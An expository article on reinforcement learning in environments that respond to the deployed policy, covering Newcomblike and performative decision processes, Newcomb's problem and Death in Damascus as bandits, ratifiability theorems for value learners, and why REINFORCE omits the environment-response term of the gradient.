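# Policy search and action-value learning when the environment responds to the deployed policy

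## Environments that depend on the policy: definitions and a worked example

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns how to behave from numerical rewards. It tries actions, records the resulting rewards and shifts towards actions that bring higher ones. Most of the theory assumes that the agent's surroundings, called its environment, respond only to its actions. A maze meets this assumption because its walls stay the same whichever route the agent tends to take. Road traffic often does not, because other road users form expectations about how the agent tends to behave and act on them before the agent does anything. Philosophers have argued about how to choose in such situations since the 1960s. Most work on how to learn in them dates from 2021 or later.

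### Careful cars and the drivers around them

*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) begins with a self-driving car that has to reach its destinations quickly while avoiding collisions. Suppose its maker tests whether it should drive carefully or aggressively by having the car pick one style at random each morning and keep to it all day. Other drivers do not know which style the car picked, so they treat it the same either way. The careful days bring fewer accidents and somewhat longer journeys, and presumably the accidents matter more, so the maker gives the careful style to a whole fleet.

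Other drivers then learn, from reading about these cars or meeting them, that the cars rarely take risks, so they cut them off more and give way to them less. Journeys now take much longer than they did on the careful days of the test, and part of the safety gain disappears. The test was run properly, but it compared careful and aggressive driving among people who expected a mixture of the two. It could not measure how people would treat a car they knew to be careful every day, because no such car was on the road at the time.

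There is some evidence that human drivers treat autonomous cars differently. Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles*, searched 25,906 recorded scenes from the robotaxi company Waymo for moments when a human driver changed lanes into the space ahead of another vehicle. The median gap was 7.58 metres in front of the Waymo car (706 cases) and 9.57 metres in front of a human-driven one (3,172 cases). The difference remained when they compared only vehicles travelling at similar speeds. However, gaps under 5 metres were rarer in front of the Waymo car. Drivers may be exploiting a car that yields, or they may trust its brakes, and we can't tell which from the recordings. The recordings also cover only one way of driving, so we can't use them to determine how the gaps would change if Waymo's cars drove differently.

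An experiment can vary how the car drives, but with less realism. In *Stackelberg Punishment and Bully-Proofing Autonomous Vehicles*, Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2019) found that people in a simplified online driving scenario bullied the self-driving car out of its right of way, and that a driving policy that punished bullying significantly reduced repeat bullying. Waymo has since changed how its cars drive. In *Waymo’s Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies*, Bindley (2025) quotes Chris Ludwick, a product director at Waymo, as saying that the company has been trying to make its cars "confidently assertive". The reason he gave was that overly passive cars disrupt traffic. This is a judgement about a whole style of driving at scale, and it doesn't show that Waymo measured any bullying.

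### The vocabulary of reinforcement learning

A *state* is a description of the agent's situation at one moment, complete enough that knowing more of the past would not help predict what comes next. For the car, it might list the positions and speeds of nearby vehicles.

An *action* is one of the options open to the agent in a state, such as braking or holding its speed.

A *policy*, written π, gives the probability of each action in each state. A car that always brakes when someone cuts in has a deterministic policy, and one that brakes nine times in ten has a randomised policy. The *deployed policy* is the one the agent is running.

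After each action, the agent receives a number called the reward. The *return* is the sum of these rewards, with a reward t steps ahead multiplied by γ^t, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. Chance affects both the actions and their results, so learning methods try to maximize the average return, called the expected return.

A *Markov decision process* consists of states, actions, a discount factor, a transition rule that gives the probability of each next state, and a reward rule. Both rules take the current state and action as inputs, so the policy affects rewards and next states only through the actions it produces.

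A *bandit* is a decision process with a single state. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", a slang term for a slot machine. The agent repeatedly chooses one of the same several levers and receives a reward after each pull. Because the state never changes, the agent only has to consider the reward from each lever.

The *action value*, or Q-value, of an action in a state is the expected return from taking that action now and following the deployed policy afterwards. In a bandit with γ = 0, it is the action's average reward. Action values have a policy subscript, as in q_π, because an action's value depends on what the agent does next.

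*Q-learning* keeps an estimate Q(s, a) for every state and action. When the agent takes action a in state s, receives reward r and lands in state s′, the method replaces Q(s, a) with (1 − α)Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′)], where α is a learning rate between 0 and 1 and the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. The agent mostly takes the action with the highest estimate and occasionally tries another, so that every estimate keeps being updated. In the bandit case the bracket contains only r, and each estimate is a weighted average of the rewards received for that action. The method stores one estimate for each state and action, and does not keep separate estimates for the different policies that were running when the rewards were received.

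*Policy gradient* methods adjust the policy directly by moving its parameters θ, for instance the weights of a neural network, in the direction that raises expected return. In a Markov decision process, that direction is the expected discounted sum over time of each action's advantage multiplied by its score. The advantage is how much better the action is than the policy's average in that state, and the score is the derivative of the action's log-probability with respect to θ. Moving θ this way makes better-than-average actions more probable. An agent can estimate the direction from its own experience, but this depends on the environment staying the same while θ changes.

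### Adding the policy to the environment

A *policy-dependent environment* is one whose rewards or transitions depend on the deployed policy as well as on the state and action. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for cases where other agents, markets, users or institutions form expectations about an agent and respond to them. These expectations can form without anyone studying the agent. *Performative Policy Gradient* (Basu, Das and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a bank that approves loans by credit score. The bank's approval rate affects how much capital people have, which in turn affects the credit scores of later applicants. The best lending threshold for today's applicants therefore differs from the one that is best once the population has adjusted to it.

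The idea has two formal versions. Bell and colleagues call theirs a Newcomblike decision process, after Newcomb's problem, which is worked through below. It is a Markov decision process in which the next state and the reward also depend on the whole policy, so the next state is a random draw T(s, a, π) and the reward a random draw R(s, a, s′, π). Both are defined even for actions that the policy never takes, so one can ask what reward a car would get for an aggressive manoeuvre that it never makes.

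Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2023), in *Performative Reinforcement Learning*, instead let the entire process depend on the policy. Deploying π induces a Markov decision process M(π) with its own reward function r_π and transition probabilities P_π. One policy can act in an environment that another induced, so let V(π, π′) be the expected return of acting by π in M(π′). The environment M(π′) is *frozen* if π′ stays fixed while π varies. The *performative value* of π is V(π, π), its expected return in the environment it induces, and a *performatively optimal* policy has the highest performative value. Chen and Huang (2025) observe in *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* that conventional reinforcement learning is the special case in which M(π) is the same for every π. The second argument of V then makes no difference.

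For questions about expected return, the two definitions describe the same objects. The draws in a Newcomblike decision process are random, but π fixes their probabilities, so averaging over the draws gives each π one expected reward function and one set of transition probabilities, which together are an M(π). Mandal and colleagues see a substantial difference between the definitions. They describe the dependence in Bell and colleagues' version as non-deterministic and conclude that "it doesn't lead to a notion of equilibrium". This looks overstated, both because of the averaging and because Bell and colleagues have a notion much like equilibrium, ratifiability, which requires that a policy take only the actions with the highest value given its own deployment.

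They differ more in origin and purpose. Bell and colleagues start from decision theory and ask how existing value-learning methods behave in environments that depend on the policy. The framework of Mandal and colleagues grew out of performative prediction, the study of classifiers whose predictions change the data they later receive. Their main concern is whether repeated retraining settles on a performatively stable policy, meaning one that is optimal in the environment it induces. The smoothness conditions also differ. Bell and colleagues mostly assume that rewards and transitions vary continuously with the policy. They argue that even someone with an agent's source code will often have to estimate its action probabilities by sampling, and that a reaction based on such samples changes gradually as the probabilities do. Mandal and colleagues make the stronger assumption that the change in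 rewards and transitions stays within a constant multiple of the change in the agent's behaviour. Mandal (2026), in *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning*, calls such conditions hard to verify and avoids them where he can.

Neither framework assumes that the other agents in the environment respond rationally. Game theory usually does, but Bell and colleagues think this assumption fits traffic poorly, because most people do not reason well about rare, catastrophic events such as crashes and rely on a simplified picture of how the car behaves.

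When the environment depends on the policy, the best policy can depend on where the agent is likely to start, because how the agent behaves in one state can change the rewards in another. In an ordinary Markov decision process, some single policy is best from every starting state. For example, a car that yields at every junction may change how people treat it on the motorway, and whether that matters depends on how often the car drives there.

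The definitions must also specify which policy the environment reacts to. Mandal's 2026 paper allows the learner to draw a policy at random before each episode, and it assumes that the environment responds to the policy drawn rather than to the distribution it was drawn from. But in the car test, other drivers could not see which style had been drawn that morning, so they reacted to the distribution. The deployed policy was therefore the mixture itself, and driving carefully for a day and driving aggressively for a day were two actions under that policy.

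### Newcomb's problem as a bandit

The physicist William Newcomb devised the puzzle that gives these environments their name, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. An agent faces an opaque box and a transparent box that holds $1,000. It may take the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). Someone who can predict the agent's policy has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if he expected one-boxing, or nothing if he expected two-boxing. Taking both boxes yields $1,000 more than taking the opaque box alone, whatever the opaque box contains. But agents that the predictor expects to one-box leave with far more money than those he expects to two-box.

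Bell and colleagues turn this into a bandit with smaller numbers: the transparent box is worth 5 and a full opaque box is worth 10. Let p be the probability with which the agent's policy takes one box. The predictor fills the opaque box with probability p, and how the agent's own random draw comes out on the day has no bearing on whether the box is full. The average rewards follow directly:

- One-boxing pays 10 with probability p and 0 otherwise, which averages 10p.
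- Two-boxing pays 15 with probability p and 5 otherwise, which averages 15p + 5(1 − p) = 5 + 10p.

For every value of p, two-boxing pays exactly 5 more. The performative value of the policy weights each average by how often the policy takes that action:

p × 10p + (1 − p)(5 + 10p) = 10p² + 5 + 5p − 10p² = 5 + 5p.

This rises with p, so the performatively optimal policy is p = 1, which earns 10. Always two-boxing earns 5.

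| Probability of one-boxing, p | Average reward of one-boxing | Average reward of two-boxing | Performative value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 10 | 7.5 |
| 1 | 10 | 15 | 10 |

The middle row has the same structure as the car test. An agent that tosses a fair coin each day finds that it gets 10 on the days it two-boxes and 5 on the days it one-boxes, and this comparison is accurate for the coin-tossing policy. But if the agent deploys each choice as its own policy, always two-boxing gets 5 and always one-boxing gets 10. Bell and colleagues draw the same parallel, in which two-boxing corresponds to a driving action that lets others cut the car off at no risk to themselves.

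The two-argument value shows where the reversal comes from. Let the agent act with one-boxing probability q in the environment induced by p. Its expected return is

V(q, p) = q × 10p + (1 − q)(5 + 10p) = 5 + 10p − 5q.

With p fixed, every increase in q costs the agent money, so the best response to any environment is q = 0. But when the agent changes its policy, p changes along with q. Raising q from 0 to 1 then costs the agent 5 through its own actions and gains it 10 through the predictor's, for a net gain of 5, which is the slope of the performative value.

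The exact amounts matter little. If the transparent box holds K and a full opaque box holds M, two-boxing pays K more than one-boxing at every p, and the same algebra gives a performative value of K + (M − K)p. Always one-boxing is best whenever M exceeds K. With Nozick's dollar amounts, the value rises from $1,000 at p = 0 to $1,000,000 at p = 1.

The optimal policy can randomize between actions. Mandal and colleagues give a one-state example in which a policy takes action a with probability θ and action b otherwise. Action a has reward ½ − εθ and b has reward ½ + εθ, for a small positive ε. Action b is better at every θ above zero, but a policy that always takes it gets only ½ per step. The performative value is ½ + εθ − 2εθ², which peaks at ½ + ε/8 when θ = ¼. The best policy therefore takes the worse action a quarter of the time, because this raises the reward for b the rest of the time.

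### Causal, evidential and updateless choice

Decision theorists disagree about which choice in Newcomb's problem is rational, and the bandit is simple enough to show how three of their answers arise.

*Causal decision theory* ranks actions by what they cause. The predictor decides whether to fill the opaque box before the agent acts, so a causal agent treats the contents as fixed. If it believes with probability c that the box is full, its expected reward is 10c for taking one box and 5 + 10c for taking both, so it takes both.

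*Evidential decision theory* ranks actions by the reward the agent should expect on learning that it has taken them. Suppose the agent does not know whether its policy is p = 1 or p = 0. If it takes one box, it learns that p = 1 and its reward will be 10. If it takes two, it learns that p = 0 and its reward will be 5, so it takes one. But an agent that already knows p learns nothing more from its action, so it again compares 10p for one box with 5 + 10p for two.

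An *updateless* agent picks the policy that is best according to its prior, the beliefs it held before observing anything, and follows it even when an observation makes another act look better. Here it compares policies by 5 + 5p, chooses p = 1, and does not take the transparent box although it can see the 5 inside. Decision theorists also call such a policy *ex ante* optimal. In *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024), the predictor would be one of the agent's "dependants", parts of the environment whose policies are functions of the agent's.

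All three kinds of reasoning start from a description of the problem, which a learning agent usually lacks. Instead, it has a record of its actions and the rewards that followed, gathered under policies that kept changing as it learned. Which learning methods find p = 1 from such a record?

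## What learning a value for each action converges to

Q-learning does not settle at p = 1. Suppose an agent plays the Newcomb bandit with both estimates starting at 0 and a learning rate of 0.1. For the first few hundred rounds it chooses by tossing a fair coin, so p = 0.5. In one round it takes both boxes, finds the opaque box full and receives 15, which moves its estimate for two-boxing from 0 to 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 15 = 1.5. In the next it takes one box and finds it empty, so its estimate for one-boxing stays at 0. After many such rounds the estimates fluctuate around the average rewards, 5 for one-boxing and 10 for two-boxing.

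The agent now acts on its estimates and cuts one-boxing to 30% of rounds. The predictor reads the new policy and fills the box 30% of the time, so the averages fall to 3 for one-boxing and 8 for two-boxing. When the agent cuts one-boxing to 10%, they fall to 1 and 6. As the agent stops experimenting, they approach 0 and 5, and it takes both boxes every time. Its income has meanwhile dropped from 7.5 a round to 5. This drop lowers both estimates equally, and the agent only compares one with the other, so two-boxing stays ahead by 5 at every p.

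This walk-through assumes that the estimates keep pace with the policy. If they lag, the agent can end up with a different policy, as a later example shows.

Q-learning is based on the *Bellman optimality equation*. In an ordinary Markov decision process, the value v(s) of a state under an optimal policy equals the largest average of r + γv(s′) that any action can produce there. The Q-learning update uses r + γ max Q(s′, a′) as a sample of r + γv(s′). In the bandit with γ = 0, the equation requires the policy's average reward to equal the average reward of the best action. Always one-boxing is the best policy and earns 10, but it violates the equation because two-boxing would earn 15 in the environment it induces. A policy that one-boxes with probability p earns 5 + 5p on average, while the best action earns 5 + 10p. These are equal only at p = 0, so the only policy that satisfies the equation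 is always two-boxing, which earns the least.

### Ratifiable policies

Two-boxing is the rational choice under ratificationism, a doctrine in decision theory, for much the same reason. Ratificationism distinguishes a decision from the act it selects and holds, roughly, that a decision is rational only if the selected act has the highest expected utility given that decision. Formal versions often need a theory of causation to make this distinction. Bell and colleagues don't need one, because they treat the policy as the decision and the action drawn from it as the act.

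A policy π is *strongly ratifiable* on a set of states if, in each of those states, every action that π takes with positive probability has the highest action value q_π. Performative stability is the same condition, stated in terms of the frozen environment. In the Newcomb bandit, only p = 0 is strongly ratifiable, because every other policy sometimes takes one box, which has the lower action value. A policy is *weakly ratifiable* if the actions it takes in each state all have the same action value, even if an action it never takes has a higher one. Every deterministic policy, including always one-boxing, is weakly ratifiable because it takes only one action per state.

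Their main theorem covers learners that choose actions by estimated value and have two properties. A learner is *greedy in the limit* if, for any margin δ > 0, the probability that it takes an action whose estimate is more than δ below the highest estimate goes to zero. Its values are *accurate in the limit* if, whenever its policy converges to a policy π∞, its estimates converge to the true action values of π∞. If such a learner's policy converges, the limit is strongly ratifiable on the states the learner visits infinitely often.

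The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the limit policy takes action a with probability 20% although action b is worth 2 more. The estimates become accurate, so the estimate for a eventually stays at least 1 below the estimate for b. A learner that is greedy in the limit then takes a with a probability that goes to zero, which contradicts the 20%.

Accuracy in the limit is a mild requirement. Bell and colleagues show that it holds in every continuous environment for a learner that stores its estimates in a table, tries every action infinitely often and uses suitable learning rates. This covers Q-learning and SARSA, a variant whose update uses the estimate for the action the agent takes next instead of the maximum. A learner can be greedy in the limit and still try every action infinitely often, for example by exploring with probability 1/t in round t, because these probabilities shrink to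 zero but their sum is infinite. The theorem also extends to neural networks if their estimates converge to the true values.

So a learner of this kind, if it settles in the Newcomb bandit, settles on two boxes. (If the predictor foresaw the action drawn, and not the probabilities, the problem would be an ordinary decision process and Q-learning would learn to one-box.)

A strongly ratifiable policy always exists when rewards and transitions vary continuously with the policy. The proof maps each policy π to the set of policies that take only the best actions according to q_π, and Kakutani's fixed-point theorem guarantees that some policy belongs to its own set. Without continuity, there may be no ratifiable policy. For example, no policy is ratifiable if a predictor sets a trap at whichever of two doors the agent is more likely to use, and at the left door if the two are equally likely. If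 the agent goes left at least half the time, the right door is safe and better, so the agent should never go left. If it goes left less than half the time, the left door is better, so it should always go left.

Learners that stop exploring satisfy only the weaker condition. If the estimates are accurate only for the actions that the learner takes infinitely often, any limit policy is weakly ratifiable. For example, an agent that starts out one-boxing, finds the box full and never experiments will keep its estimate for two-boxing at 0 forever and collect 10 a round. It does better than the careful explorer, but only because it never learns that two-boxing yields 15 when the box is full. If it had started out two-boxing, it would have kept doing so and collected 5 a round.

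In some environments even weak ratifiability excludes the best policy. Bell and colleagues give a bandit in which action a₁ has average reward 1 − 100(p − ½)² and a₂ has −100(p − ½)², where p is the probability of a₁. Both rewards fall as p moves away from ½, but the reward for a₁ is always higher by 1. The performative value is p − 100(p − ½)², which reaches its maximum of 0.5025 at p = 0.505. That policy takes both actions although their values differ, so no learner covered by these theorems can settle on it, with or without endless exploration. The only strongly ratifiable policy is always a₁, which has a value of −24. In Newcomb's bandit the value learner gets half of the best possible reward. Here it gets −24 instead of 0.5025, even though every comparison it makes between the actions is correct.

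### Learners that never settle

The theorem applies only if the policy converges, and often it doesn't. Death in Damascus, a story that the philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper introduced in the 1970s, is the simplest case. You can spend tomorrow in Damascus or Aleppo, and Death has already chosen one of them to visit by predicting where you will be. In the bandit version, the agent stays in Damascus with probability d, Death is there with the same probability, and surviving gives a reward of 10. The expected reward is therefore 10(1 − d) in Damascus and 10d in Aleppo. The performative value is 20d(1 − d), which is 5 at d = ½ and 0 for both deterministic policies. Choosing each city with probability ½ is the best policy and also the only strongly ratifiable one.

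An *ε-greedy* agent cannot reach it. Such an agent takes the action with the highest estimate with probability 1 − ε and explores the others with probability ε, and here ε shrinks towards zero. Its policy is always close to choosing one city with certainty, so if it explores infinitely often it cannot converge. It favours Damascus until its estimate for Damascus drops below its estimate for Aleppo, then switches, and later switches back. In the long run it may well spend half its days in each city, as the best policy does. But Death responds to the policy in force on the day, which is nearly deterministic, and so catches the agent nearly every time, keeping its income near 0.

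A *softmax* agent can mix because it takes action a with a probability proportional to exp(Q(a)/β), where β is the temperature. At a high temperature it chooses almost at random, and as β falls to zero it concentrates on the action with the highest estimate. It can still approach a mixture as β falls if the gap between estimates shrinks along with β. For instance, holding one action at 2/3 and another at 1/3 requires a gap of 0.69β.

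Bell and colleagues tested this on a variant they call Asymmetric Death in Damascus, in which meeting Death in Aleppo is worth 5 instead of 0. If x is the probability of going to Aleppo, the expected reward is 10x for Damascus and 10 − 5x for Aleppo, and the two are equal at x = 2/3. The performative value, 20x − 15x², also peaks there, at 6.67. The asymmetry is useful because a softmax agent at high temperature chooses evenly between the cities whatever it has learned, so an agent that reached ½ in the original problem might only have had a temperature that was still too high.

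They set the temperature in round n to n^(−c) and varied c, with larger values giving faster cooling. Each run lasted 5,000 rounds. Aleppo is worth 6.67 under the mixture and 5 if the agent always goes there, so they counted a run as having converged to the mixture if its final estimate for Aleppo was at least 5.5. They did 20,000 runs at each multiple of 0.025. The agents converged reliably when cooling was slow enough, and the plot of success against c has a kink at c = 0.5. They then did 510,000 runs at each multiple of 0.005 between 0.5 and 0.55 and concluded that the kink is real. One possible cause is that the error in an average of n rewards shrinks like n^(−0.5). If c is above 0.5, the temperature eventually falls below the noise in the estimates, and chance errors can then swing the policy from one city to the other.

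Slow cooling works in this problem because going to Aleppo more often makes Aleppo pay less, which pushes the policy back towards the mixture. The Repellor Problem, which Bell and colleagues constructed for the purpose, has the opposite feedback. It has three actions in a cycle, and the average reward of action aᵢ is

π(aᵢ₊₁) + 4 · 13³ · π(aᵢ) · (π(a₁) − ¼)(π(a₂) − ¼)(π(a₃) − ¼),

where a₁ follows a₃ and the long second term counts only while all three probabilities are at least ¼. Mixing evenly is the only strongly ratifiable policy. It pays about 2.03 a round, which is also the most that any policy can earn. Near the even mixture the three brackets hardly change, so their product with 4 · 13³ stays near 5.1, and an action's reward rises by about 5.1 times any increase in its own probability. If chance makes a₁ slightly more likely, a₁ pays more, its estimate rises and the softmax agent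 makes it more likely still. Once some probability is below ¼, only the first term remains. Each action then pays according to how often the agent takes the next one in the cycle, so the agent keeps being drawn from one action to another.

For this problem they prove that a learner's policy almost surely never converges if three conditions hold. The learner must explore infinitely often, and its learning rate must not depend on the action. Third, whenever two actions keep positive probabilities in the limit, the difference between those probabilities must become infinitely large relative to the difference between the actions' estimated values. Softmax agents whose temperature goes to zero meet this third condition. A value learner may therefore fail to reach a ratifiable policy even when one exists and is optimal.

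The Repellor Problem is artificial, but simple games seem to give the same result. In *loss-averse rock-paper-scissors*, the agent plays against an opponent who picks each move with the agent's own probabilities, and a win is worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −10. Bell and colleagues conjecture that slowly cooling softmax agents never converge in this game. They have no proof, but in five runs with temperature 1/log t, where each estimate was the average of all past rewards for that move, the probability of playing rock did not settle. They also conjecture that an ε-greedy agent's move frequencies have no limit. A plot of the average direction in which the frequencies move shows no point that attracts them, and in five runs with ε = 0.01 the agents oscillated between moves in cycles that kept getting longer.

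Convergence may not be desirable in this game. The opponent chooses moves with the same probabilities as the agent, so the agent wins as often as it loses, and it loses an average of 4.5 in each round that isn't a draw. Its performative value is therefore −4.5 times the probability that the two moves differ. Always playing rock gives a draw every time and earns 0, the best possible result. Mixing evenly is the only strongly ratifiable policy, and it earns −3, the worst possible. An ε-greedy agent with ε = 0.01 never settles, but it is always close to some deterministic policy and loses only about 0.09 a round. The same behaviour is heavily penalised in Death in Damascus.

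### What the action frequencies can settle on

Even if a policy keeps changing, the share of rounds in which the agent takes each action may approach a limit. Bell and colleagues derive three conditions on such limits. They consider bandits with γ = 0 and agents that, like the ε-greedy one, almost always take the action with the highest estimate. Let q_a(b) be the average reward of action b when the agent's policy is to always take a.

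The value of an action when deployed alone, q_a(a), must be the same number, U, for every action with a positive limiting frequency. The agent mostly takes a while it favours a, so its estimate for a approaches q_a(a), and it would stop returning to an action whose estimate ended up below another's. In Newcomb's bandit, one-boxing deployed alone earns 10 and two-boxing earns 5, so the agent cannot divide its rounds between them in any fixed proportion. Death in Damascus meets the condition because both cities are worth 0 when deployed alone.

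If more than one action has a positive limiting frequency, then for each such action a, some other action must look at least as good as a while the agent favours a. Otherwise the agent could favour a forever, because exploration would never give it a reason to switch.

Another condition applies to an action b that the agent tries infinitely often but with a frequency that goes to zero, assuming that nearly all of these trials happen while the agent favours one of the frequent actions. Either b must pay at most U while the agent favours some frequent action, or b must earn less than U when deployed alone. In the asymmetric version of Death in Damascus, this determines which city an ε-greedy agent can end up in. The agent cannot spend nearly all its days in Damascus, where U would be 0, because Aleppo pays 10 while the agent favours Damascus and 5 when deployed alone. It can spend nearly all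 its days in Aleppo, where U is 5, because Damascus earns 0 when deployed alone. If its frequencies settle, the agent therefore earns about 5 rather than the 6.67 that a slowly cooling softmax agent finds.

The same condition allows an ε-greedy agent in Newcomb's bandit to one-box in nearly every round. One-boxing then earns 10 and two-boxing would earn 15, but a policy of always two-boxing earns only 5. This does not contradict the main theorem, because the agent's policy need not converge. It can keep switching briefly to two-boxing, for a share of its time that tends to zero.

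For example, suppose the agent explores at a fixed rate, taking the action with the higher estimate in 90% of rounds and the other in 10%, and starts with a high estimate for one-boxing. While it favours one-boxing, that action yields 9 on average and two-boxing yields 14. The estimate for two-boxing climbs past 9, and the agent switches. Now the box is usually empty and two-boxing yields only 6 on average, so its estimate falls quickly because the agent takes that action often. One-boxing now yields only 1 on average, but the agent rarely tries it, so its estimate barely moves. The estimate for two-boxing soon drops below the estimate for one-boxing, and the agent returns to one-boxing.

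With a small learning rate, this process balances when the agent favours one-boxing in about 83% of rounds. Both estimates then stay near 8.8, which is also the agent's average income, compared with 5.5 if it had settled on two-boxing with the same amount of exploration. In general, the share s of rounds in which the agent favours one-boxing satisfies s(1 − s) = ε(1 − ε)/(1 − 2ε)², where ε is the exploration rate, and the balance is the larger solution. The equation has no solution when ε exceeds about 0.146. An agent that explores more than this, or that starts with a low estimate for one-boxing, ends up favouring two-boxing.

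The agent benefits here from an error that arose because it formed its estimate for one-boxing when its policy was different, and it would lose this benefit without the error. If the agent moved both estimates by the same fraction α towards their current averages in every round, the gap between them would become (1 − α) × gap + α × 5, whatever p was at the time. The gap would therefore approach 5 in favour of two-boxing from any starting point.

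Economists have found the same mechanism in the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (Banchio and Mantegazza, 2022) analyses two ε-greedy Q-learners that play it repeatedly. When the learners experiment rarely, their estimates for the neglected action go out of date in similar ways, and the two can fall into cycles in which they cooperate most of the time. Learners that update every action's estimate at the same speed avoid the cycles and learn to defect. According to *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (2023), cooperation also disappears when exploration exceeds a threshold that depends on the payoffs, much as one-boxing does in the worked example.

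Such behaviour may not last. In *Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion*, Xu and Zhao (2024) study a class of competitive games that includes the prisoner's dilemma. They prove that if two Q-learners keep exploring at a small, constant rate, only the state in which both play the Nash equilibrium is stable in the long run. (In a Nash equilibrium, neither player gains by changing only its own action. In the prisoner's dilemma, this means both defect.) But in their simulations, the time needed to reach that state grew faster than exponentially in the discount factor when that factor was high, so a simulation that ends in cooperation may have stopped too early.

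These games have two learners, each responding to rewards that the other influences, and neither reads the other's policy as Newcomb's predictor does. An experiment in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020) is closer to Newcomb's problem in one respect, because a single learner plays the prisoner's dilemma against its past self. Defecting always raises the present reward and lowers the next one, so a learner that counts only the present reward should always defect. Some learning algorithms nevertheless learned to cooperate. This is further reason not to assume that a value learner will adopt the ratifiable policy. The theorem identifies the policies such a learner can converge to, but a practical learner may run for a long time without converging.

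### Where action values find the best policy

Value learning does well when the policy it can settle on is also the best one. This happens in rock-paper-scissors with ordinary payoffs against an opponent who knows the agent's policy and exploits it. Playing each move equally often is optimal, because any other mix gives the opponent a move that wins more often than it loses. Bell and colleagues report that some value-based agents learn this policy. More generally, in a zero-sum game against an opponent who sees the policy and plays a best response, every ratifiable policy is a maximin strategy, meaning one with the best guaranteed result. A value learner that settles in such a game has therefore found the best policy.

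Whether a value learner settles on the better policy also depends on how strongly the environment responds. Aryal and colleagues study Newcomb's problem with a predictor of limited accuracy. The transparent box holds $1, and the opaque box holds $10 if the predictor expects one-boxing and nothing otherwise. If the accuracy is A and the agent one-boxes with probability p, the predictor expects one-boxing with probability p(2A − 1) + (1 − A). Raising p from 0 to 1 therefore adds $10(2A − 1) in expectation through the predictor and gives up the $1 in the transparent box, so one-boxing is the better policy only if A exceeds 0.55. But two-boxing pays $1 more whatever the predictor expects, so a value learner that settles will two-box at every accuracy. This is the better policy when A is below 0.55, but above 0.55 it earns less than one-boxing, and the difference grows with A.

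Their own agent chose correctly across the whole range. It lists candidate policies, computes each one's worst-case expected reward in the environment that policy would induce, and draws its action from the best. They report that the same approach finds the best policy in Asymmetric Death in Damascus. But the agent knew the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy from the start, and in Newcomb's problem it had nothing to learn. The result therefore shows that comparing whole policies gives the right answer there, but not how a learner would obtain the numbers.

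Bell and colleagues think value-based methods remain the most realistic starting point for real applications, because the methods are mature and most such settings respond to the policy only in part. For example, most of what surrounds a self-driving car reacts to the car's actions, whatever its policy. The researchers hope for extensions that detect and correct the failures. They also mention learning to predict expected return as a function of the whole policy, which would in principle avoid these problems, though nobody yet knew how practical it would be. Even when their learners converged, convergence was often slow for such simple problems. Their theorems don't cover methods that adjust the policy directly, and they left policy-gradient algorithms as an open question.

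## The two parts of the policy gradient, and the part ordinary methods leave out

Aryal and colleagues take the failures of value learners in Newcomb-like environments as a reason to evaluate policies more directly. Standard policy-gradient methods adjust the policy itself, but they also learn to take both boxes in the Newcomb bandit, because they calculate only part of the derivative of performative value.

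### Direct term and response term

Let π_θ be the policy with parameters θ, and let J(θ) = V(π_θ, π_θ) be its performative value. The parameters enter V twice: through the policy that acts, and through the policy that the environment responds to. By the chain rule, the derivative of J is the sum of two derivatives, each of which varies one argument and holds the other fixed:

dJ/dθ = ∂V(π_θ, π′)/∂θ + ∂V(π′, π_θ)/∂θ, with both evaluated at π′ = π_θ.

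The *direct term*, left of the plus sign, measures what the agent gains by changing its action probabilities in the frozen environment. The *response term*, on the right, measures what it gains from the environment's change with its action probabilities held fixed. In an ordinary Markov decision process, V does not depend on its second argument, so the response term is zero and the direct term is the whole derivative.

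In the Newcomb bandit, an agent that one-boxes with probability q, in the environment induced by a policy that one-boxes with probability p, earns V(q, p) = 5 + 10p − 5q. The direct term is the slope in q, −5, and the response term is the slope in p, +10. Their sum, +5, is the slope of the performative value V(p, p) = 5 + 5p.

The split requires rewards and transitions that vary smoothly with the policy. If the predictor instead filled the box only when p exceeded ½, the response term would be zero on both sides of ½. The gradient would then miss the predictor's entire effect, which would be a jump at ½.

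### What REINFORCE computes

REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams introduced in 1992, is the simplest policy-gradient method. After each round, it updates θ by adding the product of a step size, the reward and the score of the action taken. This makes an action with a positive reward more probable, and a higher reward increases the probability more.

Suppose the agent has a softmax policy with one parameter, p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). At θ = 0 it tosses a fair coin, and p approaches 1 as θ grows. The score is 1 − p for one-boxing and −p for two-boxing. The average of reward times score is therefore

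p × (1 − p) × 10p + (1 − p) × (−p) × (5 + 10p) = −5p(1 − p).

The factor p(1 − p) is the derivative of p with respect to θ, so this is the direct term of −5, taken with respect to θ instead of p. The true derivative of J with respect to θ is +5p(1 − p), so REINFORCE moves, on average, in the wrong direction. The two derivatives have the same size only because a full opaque box is worth twice the transparent one. With K in the transparent box and M in the full opaque box, the direct term is −K and the total is M − K. For Nozick's dollar amounts, these are −1,000 and +999,000.

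The table follows a learner that starts at p = 0.5 and makes the average update with a step size of 1.

| Update | p | Income per round | Return of the next policy in the frozen environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 7.50 | 8.89 |
| 1 | 0.223 | 6.11 | 6.69 |
| 2 | 0.108 | 5.54 | 5.73 |
| 3 | 0.069 | 5.35 | 5.44 |
| 4 | 0.051 | 5.26 | |

Every update improves the policy in the frozen environment. If the predictor kept filling the box half the time, the policy at update 1 would earn 8.89, which is 1.39 more than before. But the predictor now fills it only 22.3% of the time, so the policy earns 6.11, which is 1.39 less than before.

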